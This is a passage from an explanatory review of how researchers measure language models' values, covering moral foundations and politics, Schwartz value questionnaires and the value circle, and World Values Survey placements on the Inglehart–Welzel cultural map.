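People's moral foundations scores are a fair but imperfect guide to their politics. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) sorted about 3,100 American volunteers into three clusters by their scores on the five foundations and two liberty scales. The first cluster scored high on care and fairness and low on loyalty, authority and purity, and 74% of its members called themselves liberal, compared with 54% of the whole sample. The second cluster had nearly flat scores, between 3.15 and 3.35 on all five foundations. Only 44% of its members were conservative, but that was three times the conservatives' share of the whole sample.

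The third cluster is a bigger problem for labelling models. Its members scored higher on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, where their scores were low. The gap between the two sets was 1.23, much closer to the liberals' 1.56 in the table above than to the conservatives' 0.22. Yet 60% of the cluster's members were libertarians and only 18% were liberals. Strong support for economic liberty and low care scores distinguished them from liberals. The MFQ doesn't measure economic liberty, so a model's gap alone isn't enough to tell a supporter of the welfare state from an opponent of most taxation. High care scores, like Gemma 4's, make the libertarian reading less likely.

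The inference is even weaker for vignettes. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, surveyed people in Britain and the United States and argue that the political differences in ratings of abstract principles largely disappear when people compare concrete violations. If liberals and conservatives judge such scenes alike, a model that judges them differently from the average American isn't necessarily more liberal or more conservative. Kirgis's finding of a liberal slant depends on applying to vignettes a political pattern that researchers had established mainly with abstract questions.

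Models have learned the association between moral foundations and politics. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models, including GPT-5.2, either to endorse or to reject one foundation, and then gave them the Political Compass Test. The test uses responses to 62 political propositions to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Endorsing care instead of rejecting it moved the models an average of 5.8 points to the left and 3.7 points towards the libertarian end, and fairness had a similar effect. Endorsing authority moved them 2.9 points to the right and 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end. Loyalty and purity also mainly affected the social axis. The models did not all move in the same direction, especially on economic questions.

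That experiment shows how models respond when a prompt imposes a moral outlook on them, but not that their default political answers come from their default foundation scores. By asking political questions, Yuan and colleagues found that most of the models in the study already gave left-libertarian answers before any moral instruction. Someone who wants to know a model's position on taxes or policing can also ask it, rather than infer the position from its ratings of cruelty and disrespect. It is defensible to call a model "liberal-looking" if its scores for care and fairness are far above the other three, but foundation scores alone don't establish that its politics are liberal.

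## Schwartz value scores and the human value circle

According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other framework for studying the values of language models. Scores on his questionnaire bear on two questions that are easy to confuse: which values a model ranks high and low, and whether its answers fit the pattern of the value circle. Models do fairly well on ranking under most prompts, but how well their answers fit the circle depends heavily on the prompt.

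### Which values models rank high

Language models rank values in roughly the same order as humans, but with a wider spread between top and bottom. The table below gives centred scores for six values. The human column is Rozen and colleagues' benchmark, drawn from 49 cultural groups. The models answered at temperature 0, with a prompt that gave them only a title and a surname. Of the conditions for which the paper prints full scores, this is the closest to a default answer. Where the PVQ-RR splits a value into narrower ones, the table averages them.

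| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.76 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Self-direction | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| Security | 0.30 | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Universalism | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.62 | −0.88 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| Power | −1.37 | −2.71 | −3.04 | −1.93 | −2.35 |

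Power ranks last for people and for all four models, but Gemini Pro's score for it is more than twice as far below its own average as people's is below theirs. The models' scores for tradition are close to people's. The models score well above people on universalism, particularly on protecting nature, which people rate slightly below their own average (−0.10) and the models rate above theirs (0.29 to 1.29). The models' security scores follow no common pattern, and Gemini Pro's combines 0.60 for a safe and stable society with −0.75 for personal safety.

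Small differences in these scores mean little. GPT-4 gave the same score to six of the 19 narrower values, so any ranking of those six is arbitrary. When Rozen and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, Gemini Pro's score for caring about close others fell from 1.56 to −0.10, although the other three models' scores hardly changed.

An earlier comparison with the same human data found a similar profile. In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR ten times each to Google's Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024). They compared the centred scores with the median of the 49 cultural groups. All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on power and achievement. Three scored higher on self-direction, and three scored lower on security. On benevolence and conformity,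 some models scored above the median and others below it. However, the unusual prompt asked each model how well a statement matched the personality its creators wanted it to have, so the answers may partly be guesses about the companies' intentions.

Newer models have more uniform profiles. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the 40-item PVQ to ten models, five American and five Chinese, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used five wordings of the prompt, ran each one ten times with the items in random order, and centred the scores. The models favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence, placed security near the middle, and gave little weight to power, achievement and tradition. Excluding Gemini, every pair of models' profiles correlated above 0.85. The 47 Americans who took the same questionnaire varied far more,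 and some pairs had nearly opposite profiles (a correlation of −0.79).

The average profile of the ten models correlated at 0.91 with the average of the 47 people. That is a close match in the pattern of priorities, but a correlation does not measure how strong the priorities are. A model whose centred scores were all double the human ones would correlate perfectly with people, so the models can correlate at 0.91 and still show the exaggerated dislike of power in the table.

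Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. He analysed the raw ratings, but his regression included a term for each model's general rating level, which partly serves the same purpose as centring. The study had no human comparison group. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times greater for items about concern for others than for items about openness to change, while items about tradition, conformity and security were rated about the same as the openness items. DeepSeek rated power and achievement especially low compared with the other two models, which Segerer connects with the collectivism of Chinese culture.

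DeepSeek's written reasons suggest another explanation. It rejected an item about impressing others because an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini's answer also stated that it had no personal desire to impress anyone, but it chose "a little like me" because its developers and users evaluate its performance. The two models differed in how literally they interpreted "like me", which could produce Segerer's result without any cultural difference. He had also predicted that DeepSeek would rate benevolence and universalism higher than the Western models, as a collectivist reading implies, but he found no clear difference. The same ambiguity affects other default PVQ scores. A low rating for power can mean that a model ranks power low as a value, or only that it describes itself as a program without a career. Gemini Pro's low score for personal safety may have a similar cause.

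Other measurement methods change parts of the ranking. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. Four ranked universalism first and four ranked security first, though security places near the middle in most PVQ results. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose security in 77.7% of the comparisons that included security, and power in 5.3% of those that included power. Every model ranked either power or hedonism last. *STONIC* (2026) ranks the ten values using four methods. Universalism comes second under one method and ninth under another. Power comes last under three and eighth under the fourth.

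Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, found similar shifts in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared centred PVQ-40 scores with scores that GPT-4o assigned to the models' answers about concrete conflicts, such as mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. Benevolence and tradition were higher in the concrete conflicts for all ten models, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points respectively. Universalism was lower in eight models, and power, already low, was lower still in nine. The low rank of power is therefore the most dependable finding about models' priorities, while the high rank of universalism on the PVQ is partly due to the questionnaire's abstract wording.

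### Measuring whether the answers hang together

Rozen and colleagues tested ranking and structure with the same data. They collected 300 completed questionnaires per prompt and temperature from each of GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models.

They measured agreement in ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. For each of the 19 values, one takes the difference *d* between its rank among people and its rank in the model, squares it and adds up the squares:

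ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

*n* is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Llama 3.1 70B, when given only a name, ranks humility sixth, whereas people rank it fifteenth. This difference of nine places adds 9² = 81 to the sum. The squared differences for all 19 values add up to 216, so ρ = 1 − 1296/6840 = 0.81. Rozen and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but GPT-4 under the plain prompt had a very low correlation.

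Comparing the structure of the values takes more steps. The researchers first scored the 19 values in each of the 300 completed questionnaires and computed the 171 correlations between pairs of values across them. Multidimensional scaling then turned these correlations into a map of 19 points. Only the distances between points are meaningful, so the map can come out rotated or upside down relative to the human one. The researchers therefore used Procrustes analysis to bring the model's map as close as possible to the human map without changing its shape. Finally, they added up the squared distances between matching points. A total of zero would be a perfect fit. If each of the 19 points were 0.1 away from its match, the total would be 19 × 0.01 = 0.19.

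The table shows the lowest and highest misfit for each kind of prompt across the six models and two temperatures.

| What the prompt told the model about itself | Lowest misfit | Highest misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| A short biography | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| One value that matters to it | 0.10 | 0.23 |

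Rozen and colleagues call the method in the last row value anchoring. It was the best or joint best prompt for every model at both temperatures, except that Gemma 2 27B at 0.7 fitted slightly better when given an age, gender, occupation and hobby (0.15, against 0.17 with a named value). For GPT-4, biographies worked about as well (0.22 and 0.25, against 0.22 and 0.23 with a named value). The advantage of value anchoring also held when the researchers gave the two Llama models the items in sequence instead of all at once.

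The poor results in the first row are weaker evidence against coherent values than they seem, because the circle appears only when answers differ between respondents. Suppose one person with firm, coherent values filled in the questionnaire 300 times. The answers would vary only through slips and moods, so there would be no reason to expect the correlations between scores to form Schwartz's circle. A model given a plain prompt is in much the same position. At temperature 0, some of Gemma 2 27B's scores did not vary at all, so Rozen and colleagues could not compute its correlations.

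A similar problem affects Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' correlations. They pooled ten runs from each of four models and described the result as similar to Schwartz's theory, citing strong correlations such as the positive one between conformity and tradition. But only five of the ten pairs of neighbouring values on the circle correlated positively in their data. Self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours, correlated at −0.47. Since runs of the same model tend to resemble one another, the 40 questionnaires are equivalent to little more than four respondents, too few to confirm or refute the circle.

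### How one stated priority spreads round the circle

The phrases that name a value in these prompts, such as "obeying all rules and laws", come from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale. Rozen and colleagues chose this questionnaire to express the same values as the PVQ-RR without repeating its items. Each prompt gives instructions about only the value it names.

When told to value one thing, the models also adjusted their scores for the other values. The researchers arranged the 19 values in their order round the circle, shifted each set of scores so that the named value was at position zero, and averaged the results. The named value scored highest and its neighbours nearly as high. Scores fell with distance and were lowest near the opposite side. A model told to value obedience to rules would therefore tend to rate tradition and security higher, and self-direction and stimulation lower.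 A sine wave fitted the averaged curve well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

A little trigonometry shows why such a wave produces a circle. Give each value *i* an angle φᵢ on the ring, and let α be the angle of the value that the prompt names. If the named value's influence follows a wave of height *a*, then

score of value *i* = mᵢ + a · cos(φᵢ − α)

where mᵢ is the model's usual score for that value. If the researcher names values spaced evenly round the ring, the correlation between any two scores works out as

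correlation of *i* and *j* = cos(φᵢ − φⱼ)

On a ring of ten evenly spaced values, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and correlate at cos 36° = 0.81. Values 90 degrees apart do not correlate, and opposites correlate at −1. Random variation in the ratings pulls all the correlations towards zero but preserves this pattern, which multidimensional scaling draws as a circle. The pattern can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B, whose curve was the exception, still had one of the lowest misfits (0.10 and 0.11).

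With this formula, the researchers chose the named values and covered the whole ring, which guaranteed plenty of variation among the 300 answer sets. The model had to infer the other 18 scores from one phrase, and nothing in the method ensured that it would give opposing values lower scores.

### Whether shared wording explains the circle

One objection is that the models were matching phrases, so the circle came from the wording of the questionnaire. The phrase for caring benevolence is "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close", and a PVQ-RR item describes someone who thinks it is important to take care of people he is close to. A model could rate that item highly because it resembles the phrase, and rate neighbouring values fairly highly because their items are worded somewhat similarly.

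The strongest evidence for this comes from a study that analysed the text of the questionnaire rather than answers to it. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) fed the 57 items into models that convert a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar embeddings. At first all the items looked somewhat alike, because each is a short sentence about what matters to somebody. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one, much as centring subtracts a respondent's average rating, and negative correlations then appeared. With the best embedding model, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with the correlations found in people, which accounts for 55% of the variation among the 171 pairs. Multidimensional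 scaling produced a recognisable circle.

So a program that only compared the meaning of the prompt with the meaning of each item could reproduce a good part of the human structure. The overlap also appears when people answer the questionnaire. In the data behind *Value Portrait* (2025), a test based on real requests to chatbots, each item of the 21-item PVQ correlated with 2.62 values on average.

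Another experiment shows that the description of the value matters. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for instance, power, and added a definition that mentioned status, prestige and control over people and resources. On the 40-item PVQ, all seven produced the circle. In a separate test of agreement with statements about politics, ethics and personality, prompts for opposing values shifted the models' answers in opposite directions when they included the definitions. This pattern appeared only in part when the prompts gave just the name of the value. A model that had learned well how values relate should depend less on the definition.

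Other results are hard to explain by wording. A title and surname contain no value words, yet they reduced GPT-4's misfit from about 0.9 to 0.3, and Gemma 2 9B's from 0.82 to 0.12 at the higher temperature. They helped Gemini Pro much less, and hardly helped the smaller Llama model at the higher temperature, so this evidence applies to only some of the models. The biographies are a weaker test because they can contain value words. For example, Gemini Pro wrote one about a marketing manager who was "passionate about her career".

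Yehudai and colleagues also looked at how the stated value affected answers to other questionnaires. In one, a respondent receives 15 shekels and can either keep them or give them up so that a partner and a charity get 15 each. The researchers correlated each value with the choice and compared the pattern of correlations with the one from a study of people. The two patterns correlated between 0.59 and 0.88, depending on the model. For the Big Five personality traits, the figures were between 0.55 and 0.71. Matching words would not help a model much in the charity game, because the options concern money and a stranger. However, the human data for the game came from only 46 students, and the results were weaker on other questionnaires. On a scale of helpful behaviour, the pattern for Llama 3 8B did not resemble the human one (−0.04).

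The same researchers tried replacing the description with a PVQ filled in as someone with a particular priority would answer, so the model had to infer the priority from the ratings. Averaged over the behaviour questionnaires, the resemblance to people was 0.68 for GPT-OSS-120B, slightly better than with the description, but only 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. Models therefore differ in whether they can work out a person's priorities without the description.

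Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, removed the instruction. They collected a model's replies to ordinary user requests, had another model sort them by whether they expressed a given value, and averaged the internal activity for each group. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of this direction while Qwen2.5-7B answered the PVQ raised the score for the corresponding value by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale, with no persona in the prompt. Directions taken from English text also worked on the questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, which rules out shared English words as the cause. The researchers chose the strength and location of the intervention partly by its effect on the PVQ, so the reported increase is inflated.

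They found a second direction for each value by telling the model to prioritise that value. When they compared the parts that the two kinds of direction shared, the ten values formed a pattern resembling Schwartz's circle. The match was good for the four broad groups of values (R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten separate values.

Copying words is therefore an inadequate explanation, at least for the stronger models. A broader objection is that models may have learned from text which values people mention together and use that knowledge to fill in the questionnaire. The internal directions are compatible with this, since they also come from text. One test would be to look at pairs of values whose items are close in meaning but whose scores correlate weakly in people. Stimulation and hedonism may be such a pair, because Pellert and colleagues found them closer together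 in the embeddings than in human answers. If models told to hold one value match the human data for such pairs, they have learned something about people beyond the meaning of the items.

### One respondent or many

Rozen and colleagues conclude that a language model, given suitable prompts, can produce a population of individuals who each have their own coherent priorities, but that the model itself is not like an individual with one coherent set. The evidence that models can produce such populations is good. The circle appeared in all six models they tested, and again in the seven that Yehudai and colleagues tested with different prompts and a different version of the questionnaire.

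The first half is less secure. The poor fit under the plain prompt is not evidence for it, because repeated answers from one coherent person would also fit badly. Rozen and colleagues also observed that some models gave conflicting answers to items about the same value under that prompt, which is better evidence. Kovač and colleagues had also found that ChatGPT's expressed values shifted markedly with context. But Huang and colleagues averaged over five wordings and many item orders and found profiles that most of their models shared, which would be unlikely if default answers were mostly noise.

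The anchored answers show signs of a stable profile. Because the prompts favoured values all round the ring, averaging over them should roughly cancel their effects and leave the usual scores mᵢ in the formula above. These averages still form a clear ranking. GPT-4 averaged −2.14 for power over people and +1.26 for tolerance, compared with −1.40 and +0.37 among people. A persona prompt thus shifts a model's answers around a profile that persists from one persona to the next. That profile may be the model's own default or its representation of a typical person, and these data can't distinguish the two.

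A model that can imitate many different people may still have a value profile of its own. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues point out that a person can also guess how someone from another culture would fill in the questionnaire. But people can usually say which answers are their own, whereas Rozen and colleagues' plain prompt did not specify who "you" referred to.

The simulated populations also differ from real ones because each simulated person has one dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues cite research showing that about 53% of real people have none. They tried filling that share of the population with answers the model gave without a stated value, and weighting the other values by how common they are among people. Average similarity to the human circle, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.79 with equal weights to 0.83. This was the best of the five mixtures they tried, which suggests that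 a model's default answers are a reasonable stand-in for a person with no strong priorities.

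## World Values Survey answers and the cultural map

Researchers who give models the World Values Survey (WVS) usually report the result as a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. When the prompt names no country, nearly every model placed on the map falls on the self-expression side, and several OpenAI models fall close to northern European countries. The models differ much more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, and a few fall in areas with no countries.

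### Five GPT models

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the cultural map with 107 countries. They averaged each model's position over ten wordings of the instruction to answer as "an average human being", except for GPT-3, which OpenAI discontinued before they could try more than one wording. For each of the other four models, the table shows the distance to its nearest country, the distance to Jordan (the farthest country from all four) and the average distance to the 107 countries.

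| Model | Nearest country | Distance to it | Distance to Jordan | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | 4.10 | 2.42 |

Finland and Jordan are between 3.9 and 4.3 units apart on the map, judging by GPT-4o's distances from each. On that scale, GPT-4o was very close to Finland, but GPT-4 was not especially close to any country.

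All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average and GPT-3.5 Turbo was more secular. Tao and colleagues also describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4 Turbo as more traditional, but the difference must have been small. GPT-4 Turbo was 0.28 from Switzerland and GPT-4o was 0.45, so they were at most 0.73 apart.

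A model that simply reproduced average American opinion would not land next to Finland on the cultural map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States is strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, which places it closer to the traditional end.

### The rest of the survey

The map uses only ten questions. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT a much larger part of the survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each question, which left 262 variables to compare with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Overall, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from GPT's.

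The researchers then tested whether GPT's answers were less similar to those of nations culturally more distant from the United States. For each nation, they measured similarity by correlating GPT's answers with the average human answers across all the variables. They then compared these similarities with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. Similarity to GPT fell as cultural distance rose, with a correlation of −.70, but it correlated even more strongly with income per person (.85) and the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85). GPT's answers were therefore typical of rich, developed countries at least as much as of countries that resemble the United States.

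GPT's nearest neighbours were Western countries, but it wasn't a typical Western respondent. When Atari and colleagues summarised the variation among nations with a principal component analysis, GPT fell near Western countries on the two most important components but was an outlier on the third and fourth. The cultural map also has only two dimensions, so it can't show differences of this kind.

GPT also resembled people in Western countries on a test that did not ask for opinions. It had to say which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, go together. People in Western countries tend to pair things in the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

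### Twelve models from four regions

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the ten-question test on twelve models, using the same ten descriptions of the respondent and the 88 countries with complete data. Seven models came from the United States or Europe and four from China. The twelfth, AceGPT, is a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers. In the table, a higher horizontal coordinate means stronger self-expression values, and a higher vertical coordinate means more secular-rational values. The last column gives each model's distance from the average country, which this procedure places at (0.38, −0.01).

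| Model | Origin | Horizontal | Vertical | Distance from average country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 5.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| Phi-3 Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 2.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | none | none | none |
| Mistral 7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 3.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 4.45 |
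| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 3.06 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 2.95 |
| AceGPT 7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | none |

Two models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 gave no rating for homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT gave no answer about pride in its nationality. The other ten are all in the self-expression half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad treat this as a successful replication. They note that the ten models' average position (2.97, 0.59) is only 0.39 from the reference point (3.35, 0.50) they take from the earlier GPT study.

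The models vary widely around that average. Only GPT-4o and Yi lie within one unit of the reference point, and Yi, a Chinese model, is closer to it (0.08) than GPT-4o is (0.45). GPT-4o mini and the 3B version of Qwen are 7.1 units apart, much farther apart than Finland and Jordan are on the earlier map. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only recent large model in the set, is less than one unit from the average country. So the models are on the same side of the map but don't cluster around Western Europe.

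Some models also lie outside the range of real countries. Nguyen and Ahmad do not list the countries' coordinates, but their plot of all 88 stops at 2.6 on the vertical axis, and the two smaller Qwen models are above that. For the horizontal axis, distances from the earlier study give a rough check. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average distance to the 107 countries was 3.35, so it was at most 3.35 from their centre, because a point can't be farther from the centre of a group than its average distance to the members. Sweden was 0.24 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and therefore at most 3.59 from the centre. By contrast, GPT-4o mini is 5.92 from the average country.

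This comparison is approximate because the two studies standardised the answers differently. Tao and colleagues divided by the standard deviation among individuals, while Nguyen and Ahmad divided by the standard deviation among country averages. Country averages vary less than individuals do, so the later method makes an answer look more extreme. It also stretches the distances between countries, so Sweden may be farther out on the later map than on the earlier one.

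Models can be placed beyond every country on the cultural map because they can give the same extreme answer every time, while a country's position is an average of people who disagree. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability whenever they answered the question, and a country could average 10 only if every respondent chose it. A very tolerant Dutch person would also be placed well beyond the Netherlands, so an extreme position isn't in itself a sign of inhuman values. The exact coordinates deserve little weight, since changing the tone of the instruction moved one model by 2.4 units.

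### Possible causes of the lean towards self-expression

Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the text that models learn from, the values of the American companies that develop them, and the use of English in the questionnaire. The companies' values would enter mainly through post-training, when a model learns to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

Atari and colleagues favour the training text as the explanation, which they summarise as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" (WEIRD is an acronym for rich, educated Western societies). People in poorer countries are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to write where AI companies can easily collect the text, and English is heavily overrepresented. The correlation with national income fits this account. The share of a country's population that uses the internet predicted GPT's similarity to that country less well than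 income did (.69), but it is only a crude guide to how much of the training text comes from there.

The Chinese models are the main evidence against this account. Alibaba trained the three Qwen models heavily on Chinese text, yet all three fell on the self-expression side, and the largest was nearly as far along that axis as GPT-4o. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the lean towards self-expression comes more from how researchers give the survey to models than from the training text. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a model that can fill in an English questionnaire has learned from a lot of English text, even if it was also trained on a lot of Chinese. The same ten questions spread real countries across the whole map, so something about the models or their instructions must be pushing the models' answers to one side.

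AceGPT's results are also inconclusive. Nguyen and Ahmad regard it as a direct test because its developers post-trained it on Arabic text, which should have moved it towards Arab countries. As an illustration, they filled in a neutral value for the question it refused, which put it at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East. But AceGPT gave a usable answer about the importance of God under only 4 of 30 wordings, and its ratings of abortion varied across most of the ten-point scale. A position based on such answers is weak evidence about the influence of Arabic text.

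A related explanation is that people who often write online, in any language, are probably younger and better educated than their compatriots. Chinese text could therefore also express stronger self-expression values than the Chinese population holds. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) cites a study by Benkler and colleagues in which an early GPT model over-represented the moral ideals of younger people. Such a skew among writers would help to explain why Chinese and American models fall on the same side of the map, and why some fall beyond any national average. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the people who wrote a model's training text with WVS respondents.

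When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person from Jordan, its distance from Jordan on the cultural map fell from 4.10 to 0.36. A lack of information about other societies therefore doesn't fully explain the models' default answers. If the training text explains them, it does so by making one kind of answer more likely when the prompt doesn't specify a society.

The evidence on post-training is mixed. Tao and colleagues suggest that cultural bias in human feedback may have made GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular than GPT-3. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026) uses human feedback to explain the opposite result. Qwen overstated the importance of God when answering as Chinese people, and the paper suggests that human raters had preferred answers that sounded respectful of religion. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study compared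 a model before and after post-training. That comparison is needed because human feedback can be used to explain a shift in either direction.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, using a different way of scoring WVS answers. Post-training made the models' answers less varied and shifted their average in every family they compared. In Qwen the shift was almost directly towards the human average. In early Llama models it pointed well away from the human average, and the deviation was smaller in newer ones. Because the direction of the shift depends on the company's methods, post-training alone can't easily explain why models from so many companies lean the same way.

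The use of English seems the least important of the three. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, even of the Chinese and Arabic models, and acknowledge that other languages might give different results. *LLMs and Cultural Values* covers ten models and 63 questions from the WVS and a similar survey, in English and ten other languages. The language changed the answers, but the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whichever country the models came from. Most of their answers were fairly neutral, but they were progressive on some subjects, such as social tolerance. That combination could be enough to place a model on the self-expression side of the map, since two of the map's ten questions ask about homosexuality and abortion.

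### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If models lean towards self-expression because they have seen too few answers from other populations, training them on such answers should reduce that tendency. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese one. They also tested Google's Gemma 3 without retraining it. The models answered one WVS question, about the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10, as 63 kinds of people, each defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age group and level of education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the latest wave of the survey.

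For each kind of person, the researchers collected 100 answers and compared them with the answers of real respondents. Their measure of misfit is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They compute it from the share of answers at or below each point *k* on the scale, F(k):

misfit = (1/9) · Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 9

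Dividing by 9 makes the largest possible misfit 1. The table shows the averages before any retraining.

| People | Bielik (Poland) | Gemma 3 (US) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovaks | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| Americans | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model fitted its own country best, and the Chinese model, Qwen, fitted Chinese people worst of all. Its misfit of 0.436 corresponds to an error of almost four points. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, and 52% chose 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 for them.

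Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the other two models' low misfits for China to the shape of the Chinese distribution, which is easy to match because so many people chose 1. Gemma must have given considerably lower answers for Chinese people than for people from other countries, so their report that it answered 7 for nearly everyone in every country can't be true of the Chinese cases. The misfit is always at least as large as the difference between the two averages divided by 9, so a constant answer of 7 would give about (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47, more than twice the reported figure.

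The researchers then retrained Bielik and Qwen by adding a small number of parameters and training only those, leaving the original ones fixed. They trained each model on the most common answers of the five kinds of people it had fitted worst, using about 200 other WVS questions, none about religion. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese.

Bielik's misfit fell for all five, by 16.8% on average, although this training included no questions about religion. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289. Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret this as learning about American culture that carried over to a new subject. However, Bielik's misfit rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese people and fell by 10.4% for Slovaks. After retraining, its five worst cases were all older Chinese people. A general tendency to choose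 higher numbers would produce the same pattern, because Americans and Slovaks rate God's importance much higher than Chinese people do.

Retraining worsened Qwen's fit to four of its five target groups and to most other Chinese people, but improved its fit to Americans. Its answers for older Chinese men moved even further towards the religious end. The researchers suggest that Qwen's smaller size may be part of the reason. The training data for both models also contained only the most common answer to each question, while the test measured the whole spread of answers, so a model could learn its training data perfectly and still represent a population badly.

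The experiment shows that about a thousand survey answers can change a model's response to a question it wasn't trained on, but not that more data from a country brings a model closer to that country's values. The values expressed in the training text may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese text that reflected Western norms.

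### Re-scoring the answers on Schwartz's values

The cultural map reduces a model's answers to two numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead used 242 WVS questions to score 106 models and about 95,000 people on Schwartz's ten values. They marked each question as counting for or against one or more values, or as irrelevant to them. They took the model's expected score on each question and added up the results for each value. They also placed every question in 625 invented situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The scores therefore describe a model's answers across many situations rather than to the plain survey.

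Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The distance measure counts differences in both the average and the spread of answers, and differences in the average made up about 92% of the gap. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Of the 21 models the paper reports in detail, 11 had less internal variation than the least varied country.

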